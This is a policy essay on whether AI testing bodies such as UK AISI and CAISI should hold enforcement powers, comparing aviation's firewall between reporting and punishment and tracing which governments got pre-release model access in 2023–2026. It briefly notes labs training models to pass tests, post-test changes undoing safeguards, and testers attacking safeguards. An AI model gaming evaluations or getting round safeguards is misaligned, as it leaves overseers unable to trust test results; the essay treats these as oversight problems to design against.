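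The same writer points out that cooperating can put a lab at a legal disadvantage. If UK AISI tells a lab about a new risk and the lab launches anyway, someone harmed by the model could use the warning in a negligence claim. A rival that never asked for tests has no such warning. Compulsory testing would stop labs from gaining this advantage by avoiding tests.

The argument works only if the fine applies to every serious competitor, since a foreign developer outside the law could still take the £40 million. The government must also be willing to impose the fine, perhaps on a company whose model its own health service depends on. Belfield suggests a sanction that would affect even the richest lab: letting companies amass advanced AI chips only if they submit to oversight. According to theories of escalating sanctions, persuasion works better when a severe penalty is held in reserve. The EU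 AI Act, which already backs compulsory access with fines, will in time provide some evidence of whether this is true for AI.

### Whether the tests are good enough

Critics say that AI tests are too immature to justify a ban, and much of their evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's research. Labs can train a model on the questions in a test, or choose the tests it does well on. A small change after testing can undo a safety feature, so the product that customers get may behave differently from the model that officials examined. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, warned policymakers against basing decisions on evaluations alone. These findings are awkward for the institute, which also wants regulators to block launches on the basis of such tests.

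Tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety. If testers get a model to write working instructions for a nerve agent, they have found a danger, even if their other tests were poor. If they try and fail, that is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. It therefore makes sense now to give authorities the power to block a model after a clear finding of danger. Requiring proof that a model is safe would, with today's tests, either stop nearly every launch or become a formality. Even a clear finding takes judgement to interpret, because testers often switch off safeguards that would be on for customers.

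Regulators also have options between approval and a ban. Under Belfield's scheme, they could require a lab with doubtful results to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further. These measures burden a lab less than a ban would, so regulators can reasonably impose them on weaker evidence.

The Ada Lovelace Institute replies more boldly that the tests will stay poor until a regulator has power. Medicines regulators can insist on good trials because a company cannot sell a drug without their approval. A lab that needed approval would likewise have a reason to supply whatever a good test required. It would also have a stronger reason to train its models to pass, so a regulator would have to keep its test questions secret and change them often.

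A legal power can do more about changes made to a model after testing. Under ControlAI's application licence, a modified model would have to go back to the regulator if its capabilities had grown significantly. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as significant, and a lab would rarely volunteer that its update had met that threshold.

### Whether officials could decide in time

In February 2026, British regulators told the human rights committee that new powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI, but none is dedicated to it.

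Funding a regulator would be easier than staffing it. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, about one and a half times UK AISI's annual budget, and thought that regulating AI might cost more. It suggested fees or levies on the industry, which are normal in finance and pharmaceuticals. UK AISI has attracted good researchers, but a regulator would also need people who can write decisions that survive a legal challenge.

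In 2024, Belfield expected a light workload because only a few companies could afford frontier training runs, and each could manage only one or two a year. Anthropic's two reported refusals within a month in 2026 suggest that launches have become more frequent since then. Labs also update models between training runs, and each update could need a decision.

Any deadline for officials raises the question of what happens if they miss it. The American AI Security Act would let the lab launch. Requiring the lab to wait for officials would instead delay harmless products whenever staff were short. A law could allow the release of most models at the deadline but hold back those in which early tests had found a serious danger.

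### Whether the launch would just move

Narayan's point that labs could launch elsewhere also applies to a British ban, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Smith warns that British users would lose out, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, labs had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

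Smith blames regulatory friction for these delays, but Britain had no release gate, so a gate cannot have caused the 7%. The four-percentage-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to how much delay stricter law causes, though a rough one because the two markets differ in other ways. A gate that applied to every frontier model could cause more delay than either figure.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that Britain could make access a condition of selling to its nearly 70 million people, though the Institute also wanted to align the rules with those of the EU and the United States. Whether labs would accept depends on how much they value British customers and how much they worry about setting a precedent.

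oliritchie answers that it depends on the harm. If a model too easily starts sexual conversations with children, Britain can keep it out and protect British children, whatever America does. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, a British ban is little use, because the virus would cross the border anyway. Some people conclude that Britain should at least have the model, to help find a cure. He replies that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one, so the model may help defenders less than they hope. He also thinks that a country with a regulator has more to bargain with when international talks begin.

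The objection is much weaker against an American power to stop releases. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover foreign commerce, so an American lab could not avoid it by launching in London first. The US government has already stopped people outside the country from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and Britain had no say. Belfield would extend the same leverage to other countries by letting them import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. The Commons business committee is considering a less forceful version, and is gathering evidence on a global AI safety convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

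### Britain's promised bill

The British government has not introduced the frontier AI bill that Labour promised. Labour's 2024 manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In October 2025, a witness told a UK Parliament committee of rumours that the consultation had slipped into the following year. The witness expected the bill to be very narrow, because the government had said it would deal with "tomorrow's models, not today's". On 18 November 2026, the Commons business committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

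Ministers have been slow to answer the human rights committee too. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline for responding to the committee's September report passed without any commitments.

Backbenchers and peers have tried to fill the gap. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest of several private members' bills on AI, which seldom become law without government support. Others have tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko put down three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In the Commons, Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, proposed letting ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's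 *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. The government did not endorse the plan.

The government's own clause in the cyber bill comes closest to the promised law. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the bill could treat the model and its developer as a critical supplier. Ministers could then impose sanctions on a developer that refused tests, but the clause would not cover a model that was dangerous for reasons unrelated to essential services.

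## The case for separating testing from enforcement

Separate organisations could handle testing and enforcement. One would learn as much as possible from labs, while the other would set rules and penalise labs that broke them. The Commons business committee leans towards this approach, asking for a regulator separate from UK AISI. American aviation has divided the work this way since the 1970s.

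### How aviation divides the work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for American aviation and can punish people who break them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot require them. NASA, which has no authority over pilots, collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses.

NASA took on this job because of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport near Washington in December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for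 telling pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and agreed within four months to let NASA run it. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency expected to learn more if somebody other than the regulator handled the raw reports. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report.
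2. NASA checks it for crimes and accidents. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names left in.
3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the sender, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy.
4. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA promptly passes the anonymous version to the FAA and others who can act on it.

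The FAA may not use a report made to NASA, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It can still pursue the same violation if it learns of it from another source. It may then record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years.

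NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month through the system, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. It has collected over 2.3 million reports in total and issued about 8,150 alerts, or one for every 280 reports. These numbers do not prove that immunity is why people report, because there is no version of the system without immunity to compare them with. NASA also acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

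The NTSB relies less on goodwill, since federal law lets its investigators inspect records and test aircraft parts. It depends on persuasion only to get changes made. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Transportation Secretary must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. The NTSB then publishes the exchange. In 2025 it issued 131 recommendations, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. That year it closed 67 cases because the recipient had acted acceptably and nine because the recipient had not.

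One of the NTSB's successes followed the crash of a small seaplane off Washington state in September 2022, which killed ten people. A missing lock ring had let part of the flight controls come apart. The NTSB recommended that the manufacturer improve its maintenance instructions, and the manufacturer did so without an order. The NTSB closed the recommendations in April 2026, three and a half years after the crash, and a lab can release several generations of models in that time.

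### Protected evidence in English hospitals

England has a similar investigator for health care. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which gained its statutory powers in October 2023, examines failures in patient safety without deciding who is to blame. Under the Health and Care Act 2022, it can require people to answer questions and hand over records, but it generally may not disclose what it collects. It may do so to deal with a serious and continuing risk to safety, and the High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations.

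This is a closer model for AI than NASA's system because it compels evidence and protects the people who provide it. The law could likewise require a lab to let testers in and assure the lab about what happens to the results.

The arrangement may not last. In July 2025, Penny Dash's review of patient safety for the British government recommended moving the investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England. The protections could survive the move, but the investigator's staff would be withholding information from colleagues in the same organisation.

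### An information firewall for AI

An information firewall is a rule that bars a testing body from passing what it learns to an enforcement authority, and bars the authority from using that information. With a firewall in place, the lab whose model can break into hospital software could tell UK AISI about the problem, and the institute could reproduce it, suggest a fix and test the fix. A regulator could not fine the lab based on what the institute had learned, but it could still act on its own inspections, a complaint from a hospital or a tip from an employee.

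In the earlier inequality, *H* + *pF* > *qD*, the firewall lowers *q*, the chance that disclosing a problem leads to a delay. It doesn't change *p* or *F* if a separate regulator can still find the problem and punish the lab for hiding it. Combining testing and enforcement in one body tends to raise both *p* and *q*.

Aviation's firewall would need to be adapted for AI. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a description of the fault may be enough to identify the lab. Removing the company's name would therefore achieve little, so an AI firewall would have to rely on a ban on using the information for enforcement. Individual engineers are easier to keep anonymous, so a confidential channel for lab employees could work much as NASA's does.

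The other change concerns derived information. A lab might report every fault it knew of to the institute and then claim that anything the regulator later found must have come from those reports. The regulator would need to record where each investigation began and keep its staff from reading the institute's files, so that the firewall didn't protect labs from investigations unrelated to their reports.

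### When testers find an imminent danger

Without exceptions, a firewall could force testers to keep quiet about a model they knew to be dangerous. Suppose a lab tells UK AISI in confidence that a model due out on Friday can help an untrained person make a nerve agent. The lab thinks its safeguards are good enough and plans to launch. If the institute cannot tell the regulator, the public is worse off than if one body did both jobs.

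NASA and the English health investigator both have exceptions for urgent risks. NASA can still protect the pilot's identity, because a warning about a confusing approach to Dulles is useful without the pilot's name. A warning that an AI model can help make a nerve agent is much less useful unless the regulator knows which model to stop.

An AI law could let the regulator use such a warning to protect the public but not to punish the lab. The regulator could delay the launch until the lab had fixed the fault, but could not fine the lab for what it had disclosed. Written criteria for imminent danger would help labs predict when this might happen.

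But a rich lab may fear a month's delay more than a fine. For the most dangerous findings, the exception would bring *q* back close to 1, and the lab would again have reason to say nothing. The firewall therefore helps most with ordinary faults, such as a weak filter or an agent that misbehaved in a test. These are worth knowing about and, judging by NASA's ratio of reports to alerts, may be the great majority. For the worst findings, a legal duty to report would be more dependable than voluntary disclosure. In aviation, the FAA keeps its mandatory reports alongside NASA's voluntary ones.

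### Lower penalties for labs that report

Governments can also reward candour by reducing a lab's penalty for problems it reports. The necessary reduction depends on who receives the report. Let *F* be the full fine, *p* the chance that the regulator finds the problem without the lab's help, and *k* the share of the fine that the lab still pays if it reports the problem.

- A lab that keeps quiet expects to pay *pF*.
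- A lab that reports to an institute behind a firewall pays only if the regulator finds the problem independently, so it expects to pay *pkF*. Any reduction makes reporting cheaper than silence.
- A lab that has to report to the regulator itself pays *kF* for certain. Reporting is cheaper only if *k* is smaller than *p*.

If a lab faces a £50 million fine and a 30% chance of being caught, hiding a problem costs it £15 million on average. If reporting the problem to the regulator halved the fine, reporting would cost £25 million, and a lab that cared only about money would stay quiet. If the lab could instead report to testers behind a firewall, who would not inform the regulator, the chance of a fine would stay at 30% and the same discount would cut the expected cost to £7.5 million. Leniency for labs that report works only if the regulator can catch some of those that don't, because a lab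 with no chance of being caught would lose nothing by staying quiet.

The FAA's conditions would also need adapting. The rule that violations must be inadvertent would rightly prevent a lab from knowingly launching a dangerous model and escaping a fine by reporting it afterwards. The ten-day limit is useful too, because it runs from when the person should have known of the violation, so a lab would gain nothing by avoiding tests to stay ignorant. The five-year rule would work badly, because a company with thousands of employees and several launches a year would lose its clean record much sooner than one person would. It would be better to withhold leniency from a lab that repeated the same fault.

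### A technical institute that serves a regulator

A regulator without its own scientists would need the institute's help, which is hard to reconcile with a firewall between the two. If the regulator asked about a model, the institute's staff would answer already knowing what the lab had told them about it.

The institute could run two testing services with different staff, one confidential and one for the regulator. Labs would bring models to the confidential service voluntarily, and the results would stay there. The regulator would order tests from the other service, using a power to compel access, and the lab would know from the start that the results could count against it. Running both services would be expensive and would divide a small supply of skilled testers.

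Alternatively, the institute could make formal recommendations to the regulator, as the NTSB does to the Transportation Secretary. The regulator would decide, but would have to explain a refusal. The Secretary has ninety days to reply, which is much too long when a launch is three weeks away, so the regulator would have to reply within days. Some of its reasons might have to stay secret, because a public account of a weak safeguard could help people defeat it.

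The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages. A similar rule for UK AISI would address oliritchie's point that its warnings could help someone sue a lab. Victims would lose some evidence, but they might still be able to use the lab's own documents.

A narrower rule could bar the institute's opinions but let courts see its raw test records. The United States has tried something like this with accident investigations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) separates the NTSB's report, which includes its view of the probable cause, from the investigator's factual report. Lawyers still argue about the boundary. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court struck an NTSB report even though the party relying on it argued that factual information from an investigation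 was admissible.

### Testing a model without losing it

Labs also hold back because they fear leaks, and a firewall between two public bodies does not make a tester's computers more secure.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 shows the risk of giving outsiders access to a model. Meta sent LLaMA to approved outside researchers that February, and the whole model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI, includes the case and draws on 39 experts, including people from labs. Google supported the project, which deals with private evaluators rather than government regulators, but the security problems are much the same for both.

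Hurel and colleagues rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. Part of their matrix looks like this:

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals, such as weights | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals, for example by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |
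| Seeing training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |

In the risk matrix, changing a model's internals is the riskiest form of access overall, while prompting the model and seeing evaluation results are among the least risky. The ratings are expert judgements, presented as indicative. Tampering may matter less in a government test than the matrix implies, because testers can fine-tune a separate copy that the lab never offers to customers. Reading the weights could then be the greater worry.

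The study also proposes ways to reduce these risks. A lab could let testers use the weights inside a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that runs a model without letting anyone copy it. Passwords could expire when the test ends. Reviewers could check logs of what testers did, and the testers could go through security screening.

These measures would make it easier for a lab to grant deep access, but most put the lab in charge of the facility. If the lab runs the enclave and reads the logs, it can see the testers' questions. A government facility would keep the questions secret, but the lab would have to trust the government with its weights. The two sides could also use an enclave that neither can open alone, if both trust the hardware.

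### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

Governments could also leave much of the checking to private auditors and keep enforcement for themselves. An auditor can examine things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as whether a lab followed its own safety procedures or ignored a warning from its staff.

State legislators have taken up the idea in Illinois, with SB 315, and in California, with two bills. California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injury or damage. If several bodies competed to certify models, labs could choose the one that was easiest to satisfy. AB 1405, from the same year, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. This might catch dishonest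 auditors, but it would not change who pays them.

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The AP later reported that, by November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

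Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed outside evaluators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators work inside the lab over a long period, so they could notice dangers during training, whereas ordinary testers may see a model for a few weeks before launch. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

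BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review from accountability. Review lets a company and its examiners share information and identify risks, while accountability also needs standards, transparency and a way to check conduct against promises. The organisation favours independent self-regulation by industry and was criticising voluntary government testing, but its criticism applies equally to a private evaluator whom the lab can dismiss.

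A voluntary testing body that offends a lab may lose access to its models, and an auditor paid by the lab may also lose its biggest client. The auditor could please that client without lying, by accepting a vague answer or describing a serious fault as a minor one. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that who pays them affects what they report. A levy on labs could pay for the audits instead, and a regulator could choose the auditor, limit its term and have a second auditor recheck some of its work.

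Confidentiality contracts can also keep evaluators silent about dangers. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that would require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, but they do not list a matching duty to tell a public authority. If the developer then decided to launch, the evaluator might have to choose between breaking its contract and letting the launch go ahead. A law could settle this by requiring evaluators to report imminent dangers to the regulator and protecting them from being sued for it.

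### How the American testing centre lost independence

A formal separation between testing and enforcement can weaken in practice. CAISI has never had enforcement powers. Its main job hardly changed when the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

A year later, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new presidential order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. That instruction probably explains the silence that Congress asked about in August. The White House had also told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI's new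 director, a former Anthropic researcher, had to resign in April, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

The November news story that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office therefore came after months of closer control. Its sources were anonymous, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. The story contains no evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But an informal arrangement has no published limits against which Congress or a lab could check what officials do.

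In June 2026 the government imposed export controls after concerns about what Anthropic's latest models could do in cyberattacks, as BBB National Programs recounts. Nobody has shown publicly that CAISI's test results played a part. But if test results can reach officials with the power to restrict a model, a cautious lab will treat CAISI as though it had that power itself. The lab would then have the same reasons to hold back as it would with a regulator, while the public would lack the published rules and rights of appeal that usually come with one.

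OpenAI seems to see some value in a civilian tester. It talked to officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power, Hindustan Times reports, and later called for more money for the centre. It may trust CAISI's scientists more than it trusts security officials, or it may prefer a tester that cannot block a launch.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that called for executive discretion and secrecy. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test concerns weapons, but it is harder to justify for general safety assessments, which CAISI used to publish.

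The NTSB has firmer protection because Congress wrote its duties into law, including the rule that its recommendations and the replies to them must be public. A statute could give CAISI a director with a fixed term, a duty to publish, and a ban on passing labs' confidential information to officials who can restrict the labs' models. A president could still pressure the staff, but they would have a legal reason to refuse.

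## Who got access to models and who was refused, 2023 to 2026

People disagree about whether enforcement powers help or hinder a government body's access to models. If these powers make labs reluctant to share, a body without them should see models earlier and more fully than a regulator that can punish labs, whereas the regulator should see more if the powers help it get access. Labs have been granting and refusing access for three years, long enough to compare some cases, although neither labs nor governments disclose much about their dealings.

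### Bodies that could only ask

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute noted that three of the four main labs had reportedly given UK AISI no models before release. UK AISI's announcements include an April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, which in principle gave it another way to get models.

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first labs to make evaluation agreements with the American body, now called CAISI. They renegotiated these in May 2026 to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed up too. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article says every major American lab now takes part, but the five labs do not include Meta. The day before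 the announcement, the press reported that the White House was considering compulsory reviews. Labs seldom negotiate such agreements in a day, so the reports probably didn't cause them, but the companies may already have known that compulsory reviews were possible.

UK AISI's access to models had improved a good deal by then. Google DeepMind let it test Gemini 3 before release, according to an MP's question recorded in Hansard in January 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because the model was so good at finding software flaws. About 50 organisations, most of them American, got it at first, according to Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI*. The New York Times reports that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. UK AISI published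 findings six days after the announcement. It also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards for general use, before Anthropic launched them in June, a minister told the Lords, according to Hansard.

Britain passed no law on access between 2024 and 2026, so new legal powers cannot explain why its institute's access improved. The institute had hired scientists and built a record of testing, which fits Narayan's account of why labs cooperate. Labs had also built models dangerous enough that they wanted outside help. A voluntary approach was not enough to get access for similar institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore, none of which received Mythos for testing in April.

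### Europe's wait for Mythos

In May 2026, OpenAI approached the European Commission and offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but in three months it would be able to fine OpenAI. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, named three possible users of the model: the AI Office, its parent directorate and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

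Anthropic was slower, and the Commission still had no access to Mythos after four or five meetings with the company. Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic refused or the Commission never formally asked.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. On 2 June it expanded Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. ENISA and NATO were among them, but each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Months of argument followed over the type and extent of ENISA's access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos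 5.

Press reports differ on how long ENISA waited for Claude Mythos 5 because they count from different dates. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations from the April preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. Either way, ENISA got access late, nine days after Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sooner after release. BDM reports that ENISA was also testing that model by 11 September, the month it came out.

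ENISA, which obtained Mythos, cannot fine AI labs, unlike the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. This fits the claim in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the AI Office might ask for access but labs are reluctant because it is a regulator. RUSI does not name a lab or describe a refusal. ENISA may also have received the model because a cybersecurity agency is the obvious recipient for one that finds security flaws. In May, Regnier had been unable to say how the Commission would keep such a model safe, and a lab could reasonably worry about that with any recipient.

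Anthropic had proposed the access in May, before the AI Office's powers began, and the American government delayed it over the summer. A supporter of enforcement could still read these events as a success, because Anthropic delivered the model five weeks after the powers began.

### The American export order

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the national-security concern. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched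 both models off for everyone.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around a model's safeguards. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (*Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5*, 2026), Reuters reported a broader fear that military intelligence users in China or Russia would exploit powerful models. Both accounts may be true, since a safeguard matters more if a hostile agency is trying to get past it.

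The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter, according to Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for 'trusted partners'*. The annex, which was not public, listed more than 100 organisations. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) reports that the controls ended on 1 July and that lawyers knew of no earlier case in which export controls had restricted a live AI service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they might need ways to check their users' nationality. Such checks would have allowed Anthropic to keep serving its American customers,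 and under a future order they would reduce the disruption for Americans but not for foreigners.

The end of the controls did not return foreign bodies to their earlier position. Anthropic's notice about the change, on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, mentions restored access for "a set of US organizations". Business Standard reports that the status of foreign institutions, including ENISA, remained unresolved.

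On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, without an order. Only a small group of vetted partners could use the model, and OpenAI had given the government their details.

UK AISI finished testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, so the June order came too late to stop the tests. Read literally, however, the order covered the institute's British staff as much as any foreign customer, with no exemption for the institute's years of good relations with Anthropic.

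### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, for the first time, left UK AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, it said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some Whitehall officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked for the exclusion.

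On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners saw the models. The official added that the labs were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

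That last claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in the weeks before. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, its director told MPs in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official made it sound.

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the White House's request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. If so, the White House must have made the request more than three weeks before Politico reported it, which is plausible but unproven. ITPro's count of two refusals by Anthropic within a month is also unproven. The second refusal appears to involve Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, and the evidence for it is Politico's story about the request. ITPro adds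 "if confirmed".

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon when the request came. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request from Washington. This might explain why Anthropic held back a model in the same weeks that OpenAI shared one. The models also differed. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards and went only to approved partners, whereas OpenAI was about to put Astra on general sale.

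### What has happened since September

The White House reversed its decision in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that UK AISI regained access after 17 days, measured from Politico's report to the Telegraph's 11 October report of the reversal. The gap was 40 days if measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Diplomacy seems to have ended it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied the Americans, and that in a speech he credited a summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives talking. The institute's skill may have made the British case easier to argue, but officials in Washington made the decision.

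The Indian Express reports that Narayan named only one model as under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House request had reportedly gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the test of Argon does not show that those two had resumed sharing.

On 1 December, UK AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for the models to attack. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours, the first time the institute used the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them helping with attacks. OpenAI said the institute had worked with a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. The institute, which has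 no powers, had again obtained early access with the safeguards off, but the public got the results about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale.

There is less evidence for Anthropic, because the December results cover only OpenAI's models and Narayan's October announcement did not list everything the institute was testing.

### The cases side by side

The table gives the legal power each body held over labs at the time. "Undisclosed" means that the depth of access is not public.

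| When | Body | Legal power | Model | Access | Depth | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By May 2024 | UK AISI | None | New models from the four main labs | Reportedly none before release from three of them | Mostly prompts, where granted | Unclear |
| From 2024 | CAISI | None | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Undisclosed | Voluntary agreements |
| By January 2026 | UK AISI | None | Gemini 3 | Yes, before release | Undisclosed | Safety testing |
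| April 2026 | UK AISI | None | Mythos Preview | Yes | Undisclosed | Safety testing |
| April–May 2026 | European Commission | Not yet in force | Mythos Preview | No | None | None; talks continued |
| May 2026 | European Commission | Not yet in force | GPT-5.5 Cyber | Offered | Under discussion | Transparency, according to the Commission |
| May 2026 | CAISI | None | Models from Google, Microsoft and xAI | Yes, by agreement | Undisclosed | Voluntary agreements |
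| By June 2026 | UK AISI | None | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes, before release | Included attacks on safeguards | Safety testing |
| By early September 2026 | UK AISI | None | GPT-6 Astra | Yes, before release | Safeguards off in published tests | Safety testing |
| September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Mythos 5.1 | No | None | US organisations only |
| September 2026 | ENISA | None | Mythos 5 | Yes, three months after partners | Negotiated, undisclosed | "Constructive engagement", according to the Commission |
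| September 2026 | ENISA | None | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Undisclosed | None public |
| October 2026 | UK AISI | None | Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | Undisclosed | To find risks early and test safeguards |
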